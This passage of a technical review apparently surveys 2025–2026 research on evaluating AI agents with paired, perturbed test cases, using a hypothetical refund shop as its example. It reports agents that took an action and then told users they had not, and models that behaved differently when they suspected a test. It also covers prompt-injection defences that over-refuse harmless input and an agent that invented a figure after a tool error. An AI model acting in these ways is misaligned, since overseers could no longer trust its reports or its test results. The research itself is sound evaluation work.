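*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to agents, with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. The other task has a single change to the request, the data in the environment or the tools, so that going ahead would be wrong. For example, a request to send a patient's record no longer says which patient, a needed tool returns only errors, or the meeting time in the calendar differs from the one the user gave.

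Half of the tasks ask the agent to take an action, such as sending an email. For these, a program checks whether the agent made the critical tool call, and a language model judges whether the agent reports in its final message that it went ahead or held back. Both the action and the report must be correct for that version of the task. The other half ask only for a report, so only the language model grades them. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right, which is contrast consistency for sets of two.

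| Agent's model | Goes ahead when it should | Holds back when it should | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6 | 59.1 | 45.7 |

These models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Each model ran each task once, so its paired accuracy is uncertain by about 5.5 points either way.

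Because agents do better on one version of the tasks than on the other, the product of the two success rates is a better baseline for paired accuracy than the square of their average. For the three named models, the products are 59%, 60% and 40%, almost exactly their paired accuracies. Liu and colleagues also looked within each model and found an average correlation of −0.10 between success on one version of a task and success on its twin. So an agent that can do a task is no more likely to notice when it shouldn't do it than an agent that can't. We would expect a slightly negative correlation if agents lean towards acting on some tasks and towards caution on others, partly regardless of the evidence.

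Average paired accuracy varied greatly with the type of evidence. It was 67% when the agent lacked a tool it needed and 28% when two sources conflicted. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of failures happened after the agent had read evidence of the problem in a tool result.

In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they took the critical action and then told the user they had not. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An evaluator who reads only the final messages would count these runs as cautious, so the scoring has to include the tool calls.

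### Evidence has to come before the action

A correct refund can also rest on nothing. The agent may pay the right amount on the right order without having opened the record. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built a benchmark of 656 cases, SafeActBench, that catches this. Each action $a$ has a hidden list of required facts $R(a)$, and a program reads the log of the run to apply the rule

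$$\text{supported}(a) \iff \text{every } r \in R(a) \text{ is established before } a.$$

A fact counts only if the agent read it about the item in question. Reading that one charge is $49.99 doesn't establish the amount of another charge, even if the two amounts match.

Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two harnesses (a harness is the software that runs the model and passes it the tool results). In the cases that call for a single action, 37 to 67% of the agents' first actions came before they had finished the required reading. Once they had finished it, they acted correctly in 93 to 100% of cases for nine of the ten combinations of model and harness.

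Agents appear much more capable when they are asked to judge a prepared case than when they work through it themselves. Three combinations were given all the evidence for 100 cases and a valid proposed action, which they approved 95 to 99% of the time. When they worked through the same cases themselves, they succeeded in 28 to 52%. Much of that difference comes from having to work out the action. A second test supplied a proposed action in both conditions and made some of the proposals wrong. Seven combinations did 5 to 22 points better with the prepared case, and the eighth did better when it had to look up the evidence itself.

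The experiments closest to the shop's question changed the evidence but kept the request and the tools the same. Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 single-action cases. The rate at which agents acted fell by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points in the three combinations tested, but they still acted in 46.5 to 53.5% of runs. For 22 of the cases, the researchers also made a version in which one field contradicted a condition for acting, and the rate fell by 54.5 to 70.0 points.

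Those figures come from different sets of cases, so they don't show that agents notice a contradiction more readily than a gap. When two of the models ran in a second harness, on cases that had both versions, the difference disappeared. DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted in 5 of 20 cases with the record withheld and 5 of 20 with it contradicted. GLM-5.2 acted in 5 of 22 with it withheld and 6 of 22 with it contradicted.

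The average drop combines tasks where the missing record stopped DeepSeek from acting with tasks where it made no difference to the outcome. In its own harness, DeepSeek acted with the record but stopped without it in 19 of 42 pairs, and acted in both versions in 22. Some of this may be chance, since the comparison uses one run of each version.

In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the decisive record, it had called the tool that should have supplied that record. DeepSeek called that tool an average of 2.6 times per run when the record was missing and 1.1 times when it was present. Lin and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the agents noticed the record was missing, but it does mean that extra checking is weak evidence of restraint.

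They then tried two additions to the 43 cases with the missing record. The table gives the number of cases in which each agent acted.

| Agent's model | Record missing | With a warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety | With a claim that someone had checked the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23 | 21 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 23 | 21 | 6 |

The warning had almost no effect. The requester's claim that the missing record had been checked and was satisfactory made the agents far more cautious, although one would expect reassurance to make them less so. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a reaction to a claim that conflicts with what the agent can see, but the claim may simply have drawn attention to the gap by mentioning the record. The evidence was absent in all three columns, yet for two of the models, a sentence in the request changed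 the outcome almost as much as removing the record had. The two versions of a test pair therefore need identically worded requests, unless the pair is meant to test the effect of the request.

### Finding evidence without using it

Agents also ignore evidence that would help them. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would find them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, the solution was a file in the agent's working directory. The three models found the file in 79 to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in 37 to 50% of all runs, which is 46 to 63% of the runs in which they found it.

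In AppWorld, where agents manage simulated email and calendars, they could get the solution by running a command whose documentation read "returns the complete solution to this task". The agents saw this text in more than 90% of runs and used the command in fewer than 7%.

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents look for what they expect and don't revise their plans when they find something else. An agent might also leave a solution file alone because using it looks like cheating, and the use rates don't distinguish between the two explanations. On Terminal-Bench, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting from low to high increased the share of found solutions it used from 18% to 46%.

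The effect of training is more worrying for the shop. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on a wide range of terminal tasks and another on AppWorld's own tasks. The AppWorld-trained copy solved more AppWorld tasks at the first attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but used the planted command less often (3.7% against 6.3%). Training on thousands of records from a single generator is similarly narrow, so it may also make an agent less responsive to kinds of evidence it hasn't met.

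### A menu of edits

Evidence can be changed in ways other than deleting a record, and different edits test different things. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) compared three edits on systems that answer a question from five retrieved passages. For each question, Jain and Vedam chose one passage, preferably one that the model reported using and that the dataset marks as relevant. They removed it, replaced it with a passage that didn't support the answer, or added a second copy of it. The systems answer in one step and take no actions, so the results carry over to agents only loosely.

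| Correct answers (%) | Unchanged | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, 200 questions | 58.5 | 28.5 | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2, 100 questions | 69.0 | 48.0 | 49.0 | 67.0 |

Removal and replacement had similar effects. Removal shortens the input and replacement roughly preserves its length, so the models were probably reacting to the lost content rather than the length. Running both edits is an easy way to check whether an agent holds back whenever a record looks short.

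Duplication left Qwen's accuracy unchanged but slightly altered which passages it reported using. A duplicate adds no evidence for or against an answer, so it shows how much a model reacts to the edit itself.

Removing one piece of evidence can also make a model appear to ignore evidence that it does use. Jain and Vedam took 51 questions with two relevant passages each. For 13.7% of them, the answer stayed correct when either passage was removed alone but became wrong when both were removed. Similarly, if the shop's warehouse log also shows that a parcel came back, an agent that reads the log still has good reason to pay after the return field is removed from the order record.

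SafeActBench adds contradiction to the list of edits. All the edits in SafeActBench and CUE-R start from sound evidence. An evaluator can also restore missing evidence to test whether the agent stops being cautious once it no longer has a reason to be.

| Edit | Example in the shop | Right choice | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | The record has no return field | Hold back | Does the agent need the evidence? |
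| Replace | The return field refers to another order | Hold back | Does it read the field or only check that there is one? |
| Contradict | The field says the parcel has not arrived | Hold back | Does it act against what it has read? |
| Duplicate | The record lists the same valid return twice, with the same scan number | Pay | Does a harmless edit put it off? |
| Restore | The missing field is back when the agent looks again | Pay | Does it go ahead once the evidence is there? |

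An agent that searches for the words "return field" would pass the removal test and fail the replacement test. An agent that has learned to stop as soon as anything looks wrong would pass the first three tests and fail the last.

### When the pair also differs in its signature

This assumes that the two versions differ only in the evidence. If the shop makes its test pairs with the generator that made its training data, every damaged version also ends in "null". Each pair then consists of a sound record without that ending and a damaged record with it, and the usual test already covers those two conditions.

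The table gives the share of pairs that each of the four hypothetical agents introduced earlier would complete, assuming that its choices on the two versions are independent.

| Agent | Pairs from the training generator | Pairs without the "null" |
|---|---|---|
| A: follows the evidence | 90% | 86% |
| B: follows the signature | 90% | 10% |
| C: needs both | 90% | 10% |
| D: needs either | 90% | 86% |

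On clean pairs, agents B and C are right on 52.5% of the records. If their correct answers were spread randomly across the pairs, their consistency would be about 28%. It is 10%, because they pay in both versions of nearly every pair. Clean pairs don't distinguish A from D, because none includes a sound record that ends in "null".

Whether a set of pairs is safe to use therefore depends on how the agent was trained. In AgentAbstain, GPT-5.4 wrote both versions of each task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. A model that has never trained on this pipeline's output won't have learned to associate any habits GPT-5.4 has in writing the second version with holding back. But Liu and colleagues suggest that such pairs could also train agents in when to act, and their pipeline can produce new ones on demand. If a developer trained a model on one batch and tested it on the next, the model couldn't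 rely on memorised answers, but it could still hold back because it recognised GPT-5.4's habits rather than because of the evidence.

Human review doesn't settle this either. Three annotators rated 94 to 98% of a sample of AgentAbstain's pairs as well designed, but people judging whether a task makes sense have no reason to count how often a word occurs. The contrast-set experiments avoided the problem by keeping similar edits out of the training data, because Gardner and colleagues feared that models would learn new simple rules from them.

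### Writing clean pairs

Leaving out the "null" removes the one signature the shop knows about. The following procedure is meant to keep out the others too.

1. **List the reasons to hold back, and write pairs for each.** Label each pair with its reason and report the results separately. On DROP, the model scored 67.5 on edits that added a step of reasoning and only 47.3 on edits that changed the order of events.
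2. **Edit the database, not the text the agent reads.** Delete the warehouse scan from a copy of the shop's database and let the ordinary look-up tool produce the record. The same software then formats both versions. AgentAbstain's pairs about conflicting evidence work this way, since the edit changes the stored data and the tools report what they find.
3. **Look for other routes to the same fact.** If the log or an email also confirms the return, either edit those too or accept a refund as correct when the agent has read them.
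4. **Make edits in both directions.** Start half of the pairs from complete records and remove the evidence, and start the other half from incomplete records and fill it in. Any trace of editing will then appear equally often in records that call for payment and in records that don't.
5. **Have two people decide what each version calls for.** They shouldn't know which version is the edited one or what the writer intended. For SafeActBench, pairs of annotators worked out for themselves what evidence each action needed, and they agreed on whether the action had support in 95.8% of 120 cases.
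6. **Try to tell the versions apart without the evidence.** Take the classifier that searched the training data for giveaways, hide the decisive evidence in both versions, and see whether it still picks out the damaged one. It should be right about half the time. Then train a new classifier on part of the test pairs and try it on the rest, in case the new edits have left marks of their own.

Whoever writes the pairs should not have built the generator and should not see the agent's answers while writing. If a language model writes them, it should be a different model from the generator's, with a different prompt. Two models can still produce similar patterns, so the last check remains necessary.

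In a clean pair for the shop, both versions might have a customer asking for a refund on a kettle and an order record with a scan number and a date in its return field. In one version, the warehouse log lists that scan number under the customer's order. In the other, the log lists it under someone else's order for the same model of kettle. The records have the same fields, length and last line, and the agent can choose correctly only by comparing the order numbers.

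## Adding the signature while the evidence stays intact

Clean pairs leave out one case, a good order record that ends in "null". The shop should pay on such a record, but an agent that has learned to avoid "null" will withhold payment.

Evaluators can create this case with a sham perturbation, which puts the generator's marks on a record but keeps the decisive evidence. The name comes from sham surgery, in which a surgeon makes the incision but omits the treatment. For the four hypothetical agents, the table shows how much caution the "null" adds on good records, $w(0,1)-w(0,0)$, and how much a missing return field adds on records without the "null", $w(1,0)-w(0,0)$.

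| Agent | Sham test: effect of the "null" | Clean pairs: effect of the missing field |
|---|---|---|
| A: follows the evidence | 5 points | 85 points |
| B: follows the signature | 85 points | 5 points |
| C: needs both | 5 points | 5 points |
| D: needs either | 85 points | 85 points |

Only agent A does well on both tests. Agent C passes the sham test, because the "null" alone doesn't stop it, but fails on the clean pairs. The sham test also separates C from D, which the signature effect $S$ can't do.

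### Making the sham and its control

The quickest sham perturbation is to append "null" to an intact record, but this tests only a mark the team already knows about. To include marks that nobody has noticed, the evaluator can run the perturbation generator in full and then restore the original evidence.

1. Copy an intact record and run the training generator on the copy, with its usual settings and prompt.
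2. Restore the original return field in its original place.
3. Compare the result with the original, character by character. The remaining differences are the marks that the sham carries.
4. Ask two people who know the refund rules, but not the generator, what they would do with the record. If they would want to check it first, the mark may be evidence rather than a signature.
5. Run the agent on the original and the sham with the same request and the same tools.

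Restoring the field also erases any mark inside it. If a generator shifts every return date by exactly 180 days, the evaluator could instead apply the generator to a date that doesn't matter, such as the day the customer opened the account. Marks outside the text need shams too. If damaged records always arrive late, the evaluator should delay some undamaged ones by the same amount.

Suppose the agent holds back on 5% of the originals and 60% of the shams. It may have learned in training to react to "null", or it may distrust any record with a stray word at the end. To separate these explanations, a control edit puts a word of the same length but with no link to training, such as "unit", in the same place. If the agent holds back on 20% of the control records, the effect of any stray word accounts for 15 of the 55 extra percentage points, and the effect specific to "null" accounts for the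 other 40.

"None" would be a poor control word because it means nearly the same as "null". A good control word appears equally often in damaged and intact training records, or in neither. Using several is better than using one. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) describes automated checks that would help. They scan every user message for banned words tied to a particular group of tools, and screen tool descriptions for comparative wording.

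The agent from before perturbation training is a second control, since any language model may treat "null" as a database fault. If this earlier version also holds back on 60% of the shams, the agent didn't learn the behaviour from the generator.

### A tag that triggers needless searches

Yang and colleagues, whose agent made needless web searches when it saw a meaningless tag, used untagged questions and untrained models as comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 500 factual and 500 maths questions. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it earned a reward only for a correct final answer. In each training run, they added the same tag to every question in one half of the data and left the other half untagged. For example, every factual question might start with a line naming a web index as its source.

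They then gave the trained model each test question twice, with and without the tag, and calculated

$$\Delta\text{Search} = \text{search rate with the tag} - \text{search rate without it}.$$

Searching the web doesn't help with the maths questions, so a large positive difference means the tag is driving the choice of tool. The table shows the results for three tags that had accompanied the factual questions. DeepMath is the source of the maths training questions, and GSM8K is a set of school word problems the model had not trained on.

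| Tag | DeepMath: with / without | Difference | GSM8K: with / without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index named as source | 22.6% / 2.7% | +19.9 | 40.1% / 0.9% | +39.2 |
| The word "reference" | 9.5% / 1.8% | +7.7 | 21.3% / 1.2% | +20.1 |
| Request to mark the final answer | 23.4% / 1.7% | +21.7 | 9.5% / 0.0% | +9.5 |

Before training, none of these tags changed the search rate by more than 0.4 points. In a model trained without tags, the largest change was 1.8 points. The large differences therefore came from training with the tags.

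Final-answer accuracy could hide the extra searches. On GSM8K, it was 83.0% with the web-index tag and 84.4% without it. The model could make a pointless search, ignore the result and still solve the problem.

The tags on the maths half, which resembled bits of code such as the header of a Python notebook, had much less effect. Yang and colleagues measured whether they caused needless Python calls on factual questions, and the largest increase was 5.2 points. Most of that increase did not come from training with tags, because the same tag raised Python calls by 3.4 points in the untrained model and 4.1 points in the model trained without tags.

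Yang and colleagues think the difference arose because the model got better at factual questions during training but not at maths. Its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions and stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. To check whether the code-like tags were simply weaker, they swapped the two sets. Search-like tags on maths questions still produced no clear rise in Python calls. Code-like tags on factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points, so a tag seems to work best when its meaning fits the tool.

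The evidence that skill plays a role is weaker than the evidence for the shortcut. It comes from only two tasks, which also differ in their tools and subject matter, and from one 7-billion-parameter model with one run per condition. But if the explanation is right, the shop has reason to worry, because its agent is good at looking up orders and "null" fits naturally with querying the warehouse log for missing data.

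The shortcut weakened when the tag became less reliable. Yang and colleagues used a request to mark the final answer as the tag and varied the share of tagged training questions that were factual. The difference on DeepMath was 21.7 points at 100%, 11.7 points at 80%, zero at 70%, and about 1 to 2 points at 60% and 50%. This supports adding sham perturbations to the training data, but the threshold comes from a single tag and 30 training steps, and it could change with another tag or a longer run.

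They also found a reward that removed the effect without changing the data. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the total reward became

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5\,n,$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of unnecessary calls. With this reward, no tag changed the search rate on maths by more than 0.3 points, and accuracy held up. These tests cover only maths questions, where a model that had stopped searching altogether would also do well.

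The shop could not copy the reward unchanged, because the reward's judge treats double-checking as unnecessary, and a cautious agent should often double-check. A judge for refunds would have to penalise a query to the warehouse log only when the order record is already enough to decide the refund.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Similar shortcuts appear in models fine-tuned against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the text a model reads. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these defences on harmless inputs, using three test sets, each meant to vary only the position of a question, the presence of certain words, or the topic.

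For the position test, Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. On general-knowledge questions, a Llama 3 model trained with a defence called StruQ failed to answer 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. A Mistral model trained with another defence, SecAlign, failed to answer 1.1% of the first and 89.6% of the second. Li and colleagues call these failures refusals, but they counted any reply without a recognisable answer, including empty ones.

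The Llama result has another possible explanation. The Llama prompt put the second question in a separate input field, and StruQ trains models to treat such fields as data rather than instructions. Leaving that question unanswered may be partly what the model was trained to do. The Mistral prompt had no separate field, so its result is better evidence that position matters.

The word test pairs each harmless prompt with two edited copies. One contains a word common in attack data, and the other contains a random technical term of similar length and part of speech. The random term is a control, like "unit" in the shop. Li and colleagues report that the random term did not raise refusals, but they give no separate figures for it.

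The largest increase in rejections that Li and colleagues report comes from comparing different prompts. The external filter LakeraGuard rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of harmless prompts containing attack-related words, a difference of 49.4 points. When they deleted those words from the second set, LakeraGuard still rejected 47.7%. The words therefore accounted for only about 11 points of the difference, and something else about those prompts accounted for the rest. For another filter, ProtectAIv2, deleting the words cut rejections from 53.9% to 23.8%. A sham record therefore needs to be compared with its own original rather than with a different good record.

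The topic test is less informative because it doesn't separate the effect of topic from that of position. Accuracy on science, maths and general-knowledge questions fell after the defence training, which Li and colleagues attribute to unfamiliar topics. But for three of the four fine-tuned models, the reported averages match those from the two-question prompts, so much of the drop comes from unanswered second questions.

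### Reacting to the words instead of their source

Sometimes the decisive evidence is who wrote a sentence. For example, a developer is allowed to lift a restriction, but a user isn't. Chat systems show where each piece of text came from by labeling it with a role, such as "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the customer's message or "tool" for a tool's output.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested whether models respect the difference between a user's message and a developer's instructions by putting the same sentence lifting a restriction in one or the other. The original GPT-3.5 refused the request 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% of the time when it came from the developer. After security fine-tuning, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. The fine-tuned model would have scored almost perfectly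 on a test that put the sentence only in the user's message, even though the source now had almost no effect on whether it refused.

The developer's version is a kind of sham, because the suspicious sentence is there but the developer has the authority to write it. It is imperfect because the instructions then contain both a restriction and its removal, so a careful model might reasonably refuse. But both models faced the same ambiguity, and only the fine-tuned one treated the two sources almost identically.

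Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 on about 2,300 harmless examples to treat the user's text as material to work on, not as instructions. When they swapped the system and user texts, the model's output hardly changed. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions, whether they were labeled as system or user text.

Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced this problem but exposed another. The model treated the text nearest the start of the prompt as the real instructions. On one test, putting a general sentence before the main instruction cut its score from 100% to below 50%. Wang and colleagues separated the effect of the words from the effect of their position by inserting blank filler in one experiment and changing only the position numbers that encode word order in another. In both experiments, the model failed more often as the distance from the start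 grew.

An agent that passes a sham test after retraining may likewise have learned to rely on another mark. If the shop adds good records ending in "null" to its training data, it should repeat the test with shams that carry all of the generator's marks, including those absent from the added records.

Wang and colleagues also tried making the legitimate signal easier to learn by widening the gap between the position numbers of the system and user text. With the wider gap, Llama resisted 62% of attempts to extract the developer's instructions, up from 33%. Similarly, the shop could have its database write "no return recorded" instead of leaving the field out. An explicit entry may be as easy to learn as the "null".

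Measurements of models' internal activity suggest why wording influences them more than labels do. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) put identical web text under different role labels and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the label from a model's internal activity. It then applied the probe to real user messages relabelled as tool output. In four models, the probe still gave an average probability of 76 to 88% that the text came from a user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. The style of the text affected the models' internal activity more than the label did.

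A probe measures only what a classifier can read from the model, so a behavioural test is still needed to show what the model will do. But the probe result makes a shortcut based on writing style more plausible. A generator that writes all its damaged records in the same style could leave a strong signature even if no single word marks them as damaged.

### Scenes that look staged

The whole scenario can be a signature too. Suppose the damaged training records belong to customers called "Test User", with order number 12345 and a price of exactly 100 dollars. The agent may learn to be careful whenever a case looks artificial. It would then do well in any test that looks artificial but badly with real customers.

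Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) measured it in models that control a robot or advise on what a robot should do. Each of the eleven tasks combines an ordinary request with a hidden danger. In one, the operator asks the robot to refrigerate everything that needs to stay cold, and one of the items is a Salmonella culture. Alt ran the tasks in six settings, from chatting about an imagined robot to controlling a simulated arm.

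In 255 of its 660 episodes with a hazard, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's written reasoning appeared to treat the episode as a possible test. The model acted unsafely in 24% of those episodes and in 39% of the others. Such reasoning and unsafe actions both varied with the setting, so the difference may not mean that the model acts more safely when its reasoning treats an episode as a test.

| Setting | Suspected a test | Acted unsafely |
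|---|---|---|
| Chat about an imagined robot | 61% | 2% |
| Chat as the robot | 43% | 1% |
| Camera image | 33% | 21% |
| Written plan of robot commands | 57% | 49% |
| Step-by-step control through text | 9% | 48% |
| Step-by-step control of a simulated arm | 29% | 80% |

Suspicion was most common in chat about an imagined robot, where the model almost never acted unsafely anyway. If suspicion had no effect and every episode had the average unsafe rate for its setting, the unsafe rate would still be about 28% with suspicion and 37% without it. The mix of settings alone could therefore explain more than half of the 15-point gap, and differences between the eleven tasks might explain some of the rest.

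The hazard itself could also cause both the refusal and the suspicion. A model that notices the Salmonella may refuse the request and also wonder whether someone planted the culture as a test. Alt found that models often suspected a test in early versions of the benchmark, which presented the hazard immediately, and therefore added one or two harmless tasks before it. Suspicion doesn't always lead to caution, however. In one episode, DeepSeek wrote that it was probably in a simulated test, guessed that it was supposed to pour bleach into acid, and did so.

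A model's behavior may depend on what kind of test it suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that a model complied 57.3% of the time when it reasoned that it was being tested for capability, but only 25.2% when it reasoned that it was being tested for safety. Inserting such thoughts into the model's reasoning also shifted its compliance, so the link is at least partly causal. A refund agent might therefore pay too readily if it expects a test of efficiency, or refuse everyone if it expects a test of caution.

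Counting how often models write that they suspect a test misses much of this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on behaviour mixed. It also describes models that were trained on documents about how evaluations work and then scored safer without mentioning a test.

Changing the model's internal activity isn't a clean experiment either, because suppressing suspicion may also suppress caution. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found 5,000 neurons in each of several models that behaved differently when the model wrote about being tested. Holding these neurons at their usual level almost eliminated such remarks. In QwQ-32B, it also reduced refusals, even in runs with no such remarks, and the loss of the remarks explained only 4 to 10% of that reduction. The same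 neurons contribute directly to refusal, and preserving that contribution restored about half of the lost refusals.

### Randomising how real the scene looks

A better experiment changes the scene without changing the model. For each run of a refund case, the evaluator randomly chooses whether the agent sees ordinary incidental details or staged ones. Because the choice is random, it can't depend on the setting, the difficulty of the case or whether the agent has noticed a problem. Each version needs cases with sound evidence and cases with missing evidence, which gives the same four conditions as before, with staged details in place of the "null".

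*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial model for this. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B 2,587 pairs of prompts, each describing the same task once as real and once as hypothetical. It refused outright in 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. In a related experiment with 35 models, they compared runs on identical harmless prompts. Compliance differed by 0.14 percentage points on average and never by more than 0.83, so random variation in the test software was small.

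The experiment with 35 models also shows why an evaluator shouldn't simply announce that a case is real. The models complied with 18.0% of the original harmful requests. This fell to 12.2% with an added statement that the situation was real, and to 13.2% with one that a grader would assess the answer. The two statements are opposites but had nearly the same effect, perhaps because either one makes a model more careful. In the shop, the evaluator should change the names, order numbers and prices, and keep the request the same.

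Experiments need to control for format separately. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Nayan et al., 2026) tests open models on prompts whose format (a rigid test template or casual writing) varies independently of their purpose (testing a model or helping a user). Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 at distinguishing tests from real use on ordinary transcripts (0.5 is chance), but 0.508 on these prompts, because it had been recognising the format.

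Some tasks look like tests no matter how realistic the environment is. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates the nature of the task from the realism of the environment, which includes the user's behaviour and the tool results. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) examines the environment alone by recreating harmless sessions from real use. If a model takes such a re-creation for a test, the task can't be the reason, because it came from real use. The shop could rebuild a few routine refunds in its test system and see whether the agent can tell them from the originals.

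Real sessions are also a good starting point for the realistic version. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) builds tests by continuing real agent sessions and measures their realism with a win rate, which is how often a judge shown a test transcript and a real one picks the test as the real one. Some of the real transcripts include misbehaviour, so the judge can't identify the test by misbehaviour alone. The audit compares each continuation's win rate with that of its original session, since some real sessions already look odd.

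For the shop, the evaluator should first confirm that the ordinary version has a clearly higher win rate than the staged one, then mainly compare the rate of cautious acts in the two versions across all runs, whether or not the agent mentions a test. Counting only the runs where the agent states a suspicion would undo the randomisation, because the agent's own reasoning would again decide which runs count. If the agent holds back on 5% of sound records with ordinary details and 30% of the same records with staged ones, the staged details cause 25 percentage points of unneeded caution. If it also catches 90% of missing return fields in staged cases but only 50% in ordinary ones, the staged test overstates how well the agent will protect the shop from real errors.

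## Testing on failures the generator did not make

In the live shop, the dangerous records will lack a return field and won't end in "null". How often the agent acts cautiously on such records is $w(1,0)$, which neither the usual held-out test nor a sham perturbation measures. Clean pairs measure it, but they reflect an evaluator's particular idea of what broken evidence looks like.

Evaluators can move away from the training data in stages. They can first have a second program delete return fields. Next, they can test a kind of damage that training left out, such as a refund going to a stranger's bank account. Finally, they can collect failures that nobody introduced deliberately, such as the records from a morning when the warehouse scanner went offline. Each stage is closer to real use, but a poor score becomes harder to explain because more than the generator's signature has changed.

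### The same damage from another generator

Changing only the generator gives the cleanest comparison. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *HalluPeer*, a benchmark for finding false claims in peer reviews of scientific papers. The language model Qwen3-32B rewrote sentences in human-written reviews so that the paper no longer supported them, for example by changing a number or falsely claiming that an experiment was missing. The researchers fine-tuned detectors on the altered reviews, then had two other models, Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, insert false claims in new test reviews.

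The best detector had an F1 score of about 0.9 on Qwen's claims (F1 combines the share of false claims a detector finds with the share of the claims it flags that are false). Testing on claims from a different generator changed F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so the detectors had not relied much on patterns specific to Qwen.

The agents could still have relied on features shared by all three generators, which followed the same instructions and each placed a machine-written sentence in a human-written review. A detector that recognised machine-written sentences would pass this test. The pipeline discards any rewrite that keeps the original meaning, but those rewrites would have made good sham perturbations because they have a language model's wording and leave the claim unchanged.

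The shop's second generator should therefore use a different method from the first, not just have a different author. If the first is a language model, the second could be a fixed rule that deletes the field in the database. Suppose the agent holds back on 95% of the first generator's damaged records and 20% of the second's. Both sets of records lack the same field, so the gap probably comes from other traces the first generator leaves in its records.

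### A kind of damage that training left out

An agent can learn a rule that works for one kind of damage and fails for another, even when the damage carries no signature. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on one image distortion beat people at recognising objects under that distortion but did very badly under others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on pictures with uniform noise, although the two look much alike to a person.

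Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied several kinds of damage in agents that look up places, phone numbers and ticket prices with twelve tools. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on successful runs only. When a necessary tool returned a fatal error and no other tool could do the job, this agent refused to answer in only 0.2% of cases. In one run, the distance tool returned a message that it was unavailable, and the agent gave the user a distance of 10,343.2 metres.

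Their remedy, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, perturbs 30% of the training runs with three operators. Let $a$ be an action and $o$ the observation that follows.

- **Feedback perturbation** turns $(a_i, o_i)$ into $(a_i, o_{\text{change}}, a_i', o_i)$. The tool's reply announces a change, such as a replacement for an obsolete tool, and the agent learns to make the corrected call $a_i'$.
- **Solvability perturbation** turns $(a_i, o_i, a_{i+1})$ into $(a_i, o_{\text{fatal}}, a_{\text{end}})$. The tool returns a fatal error, and the agent learns to refuse.
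- **Symbolic perturbation** rewrites the names and descriptions of tools but leaves their functions alone.

The table shows four tests after 800 training steps. The first three columns give the change in accuracy from unperturbed tasks, in percentage points. The last gives the refusal rate, as a percentage, when a fatal error makes the task impossible.

| Training data | Familiar tool has a new purpose | Error names a replacement tool | Tools depend on each other in reverse order | Refuses after a fatal error |
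|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean runs only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| All three operators | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |
| Feedback perturbation only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Solvability perturbation only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Symbolic perturbation only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |

The agent refused only if its training data contained fatal errors followed by refusals. Lv and colleagues conclude that adapting to an error and recognising an impossible task are separate abilities. The contrast between 99.2% and 1.7% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because training on feedback perturbation, where the right response is always to carry on, gives an agent no reason to refuse.

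The 99.6% also comes from the kind of failure that the training data contained. An agent could reach that score by recognising when no tool can finish the job, or by refusing after any message that resembles a fatal error. Lv and colleagues scored refusals only on impossible tasks, so they did not directly measure how often the agent refuses tasks it could finish. The test with a replacement tool checks this indirectly, because the agent sees an error but can still finish the task. The agent trained on clean runs failed to adapt and lost 45.3 points there. An agent that refused at every error would presumably have lost about as much, but the one trained with all three operators lost only 5.3.

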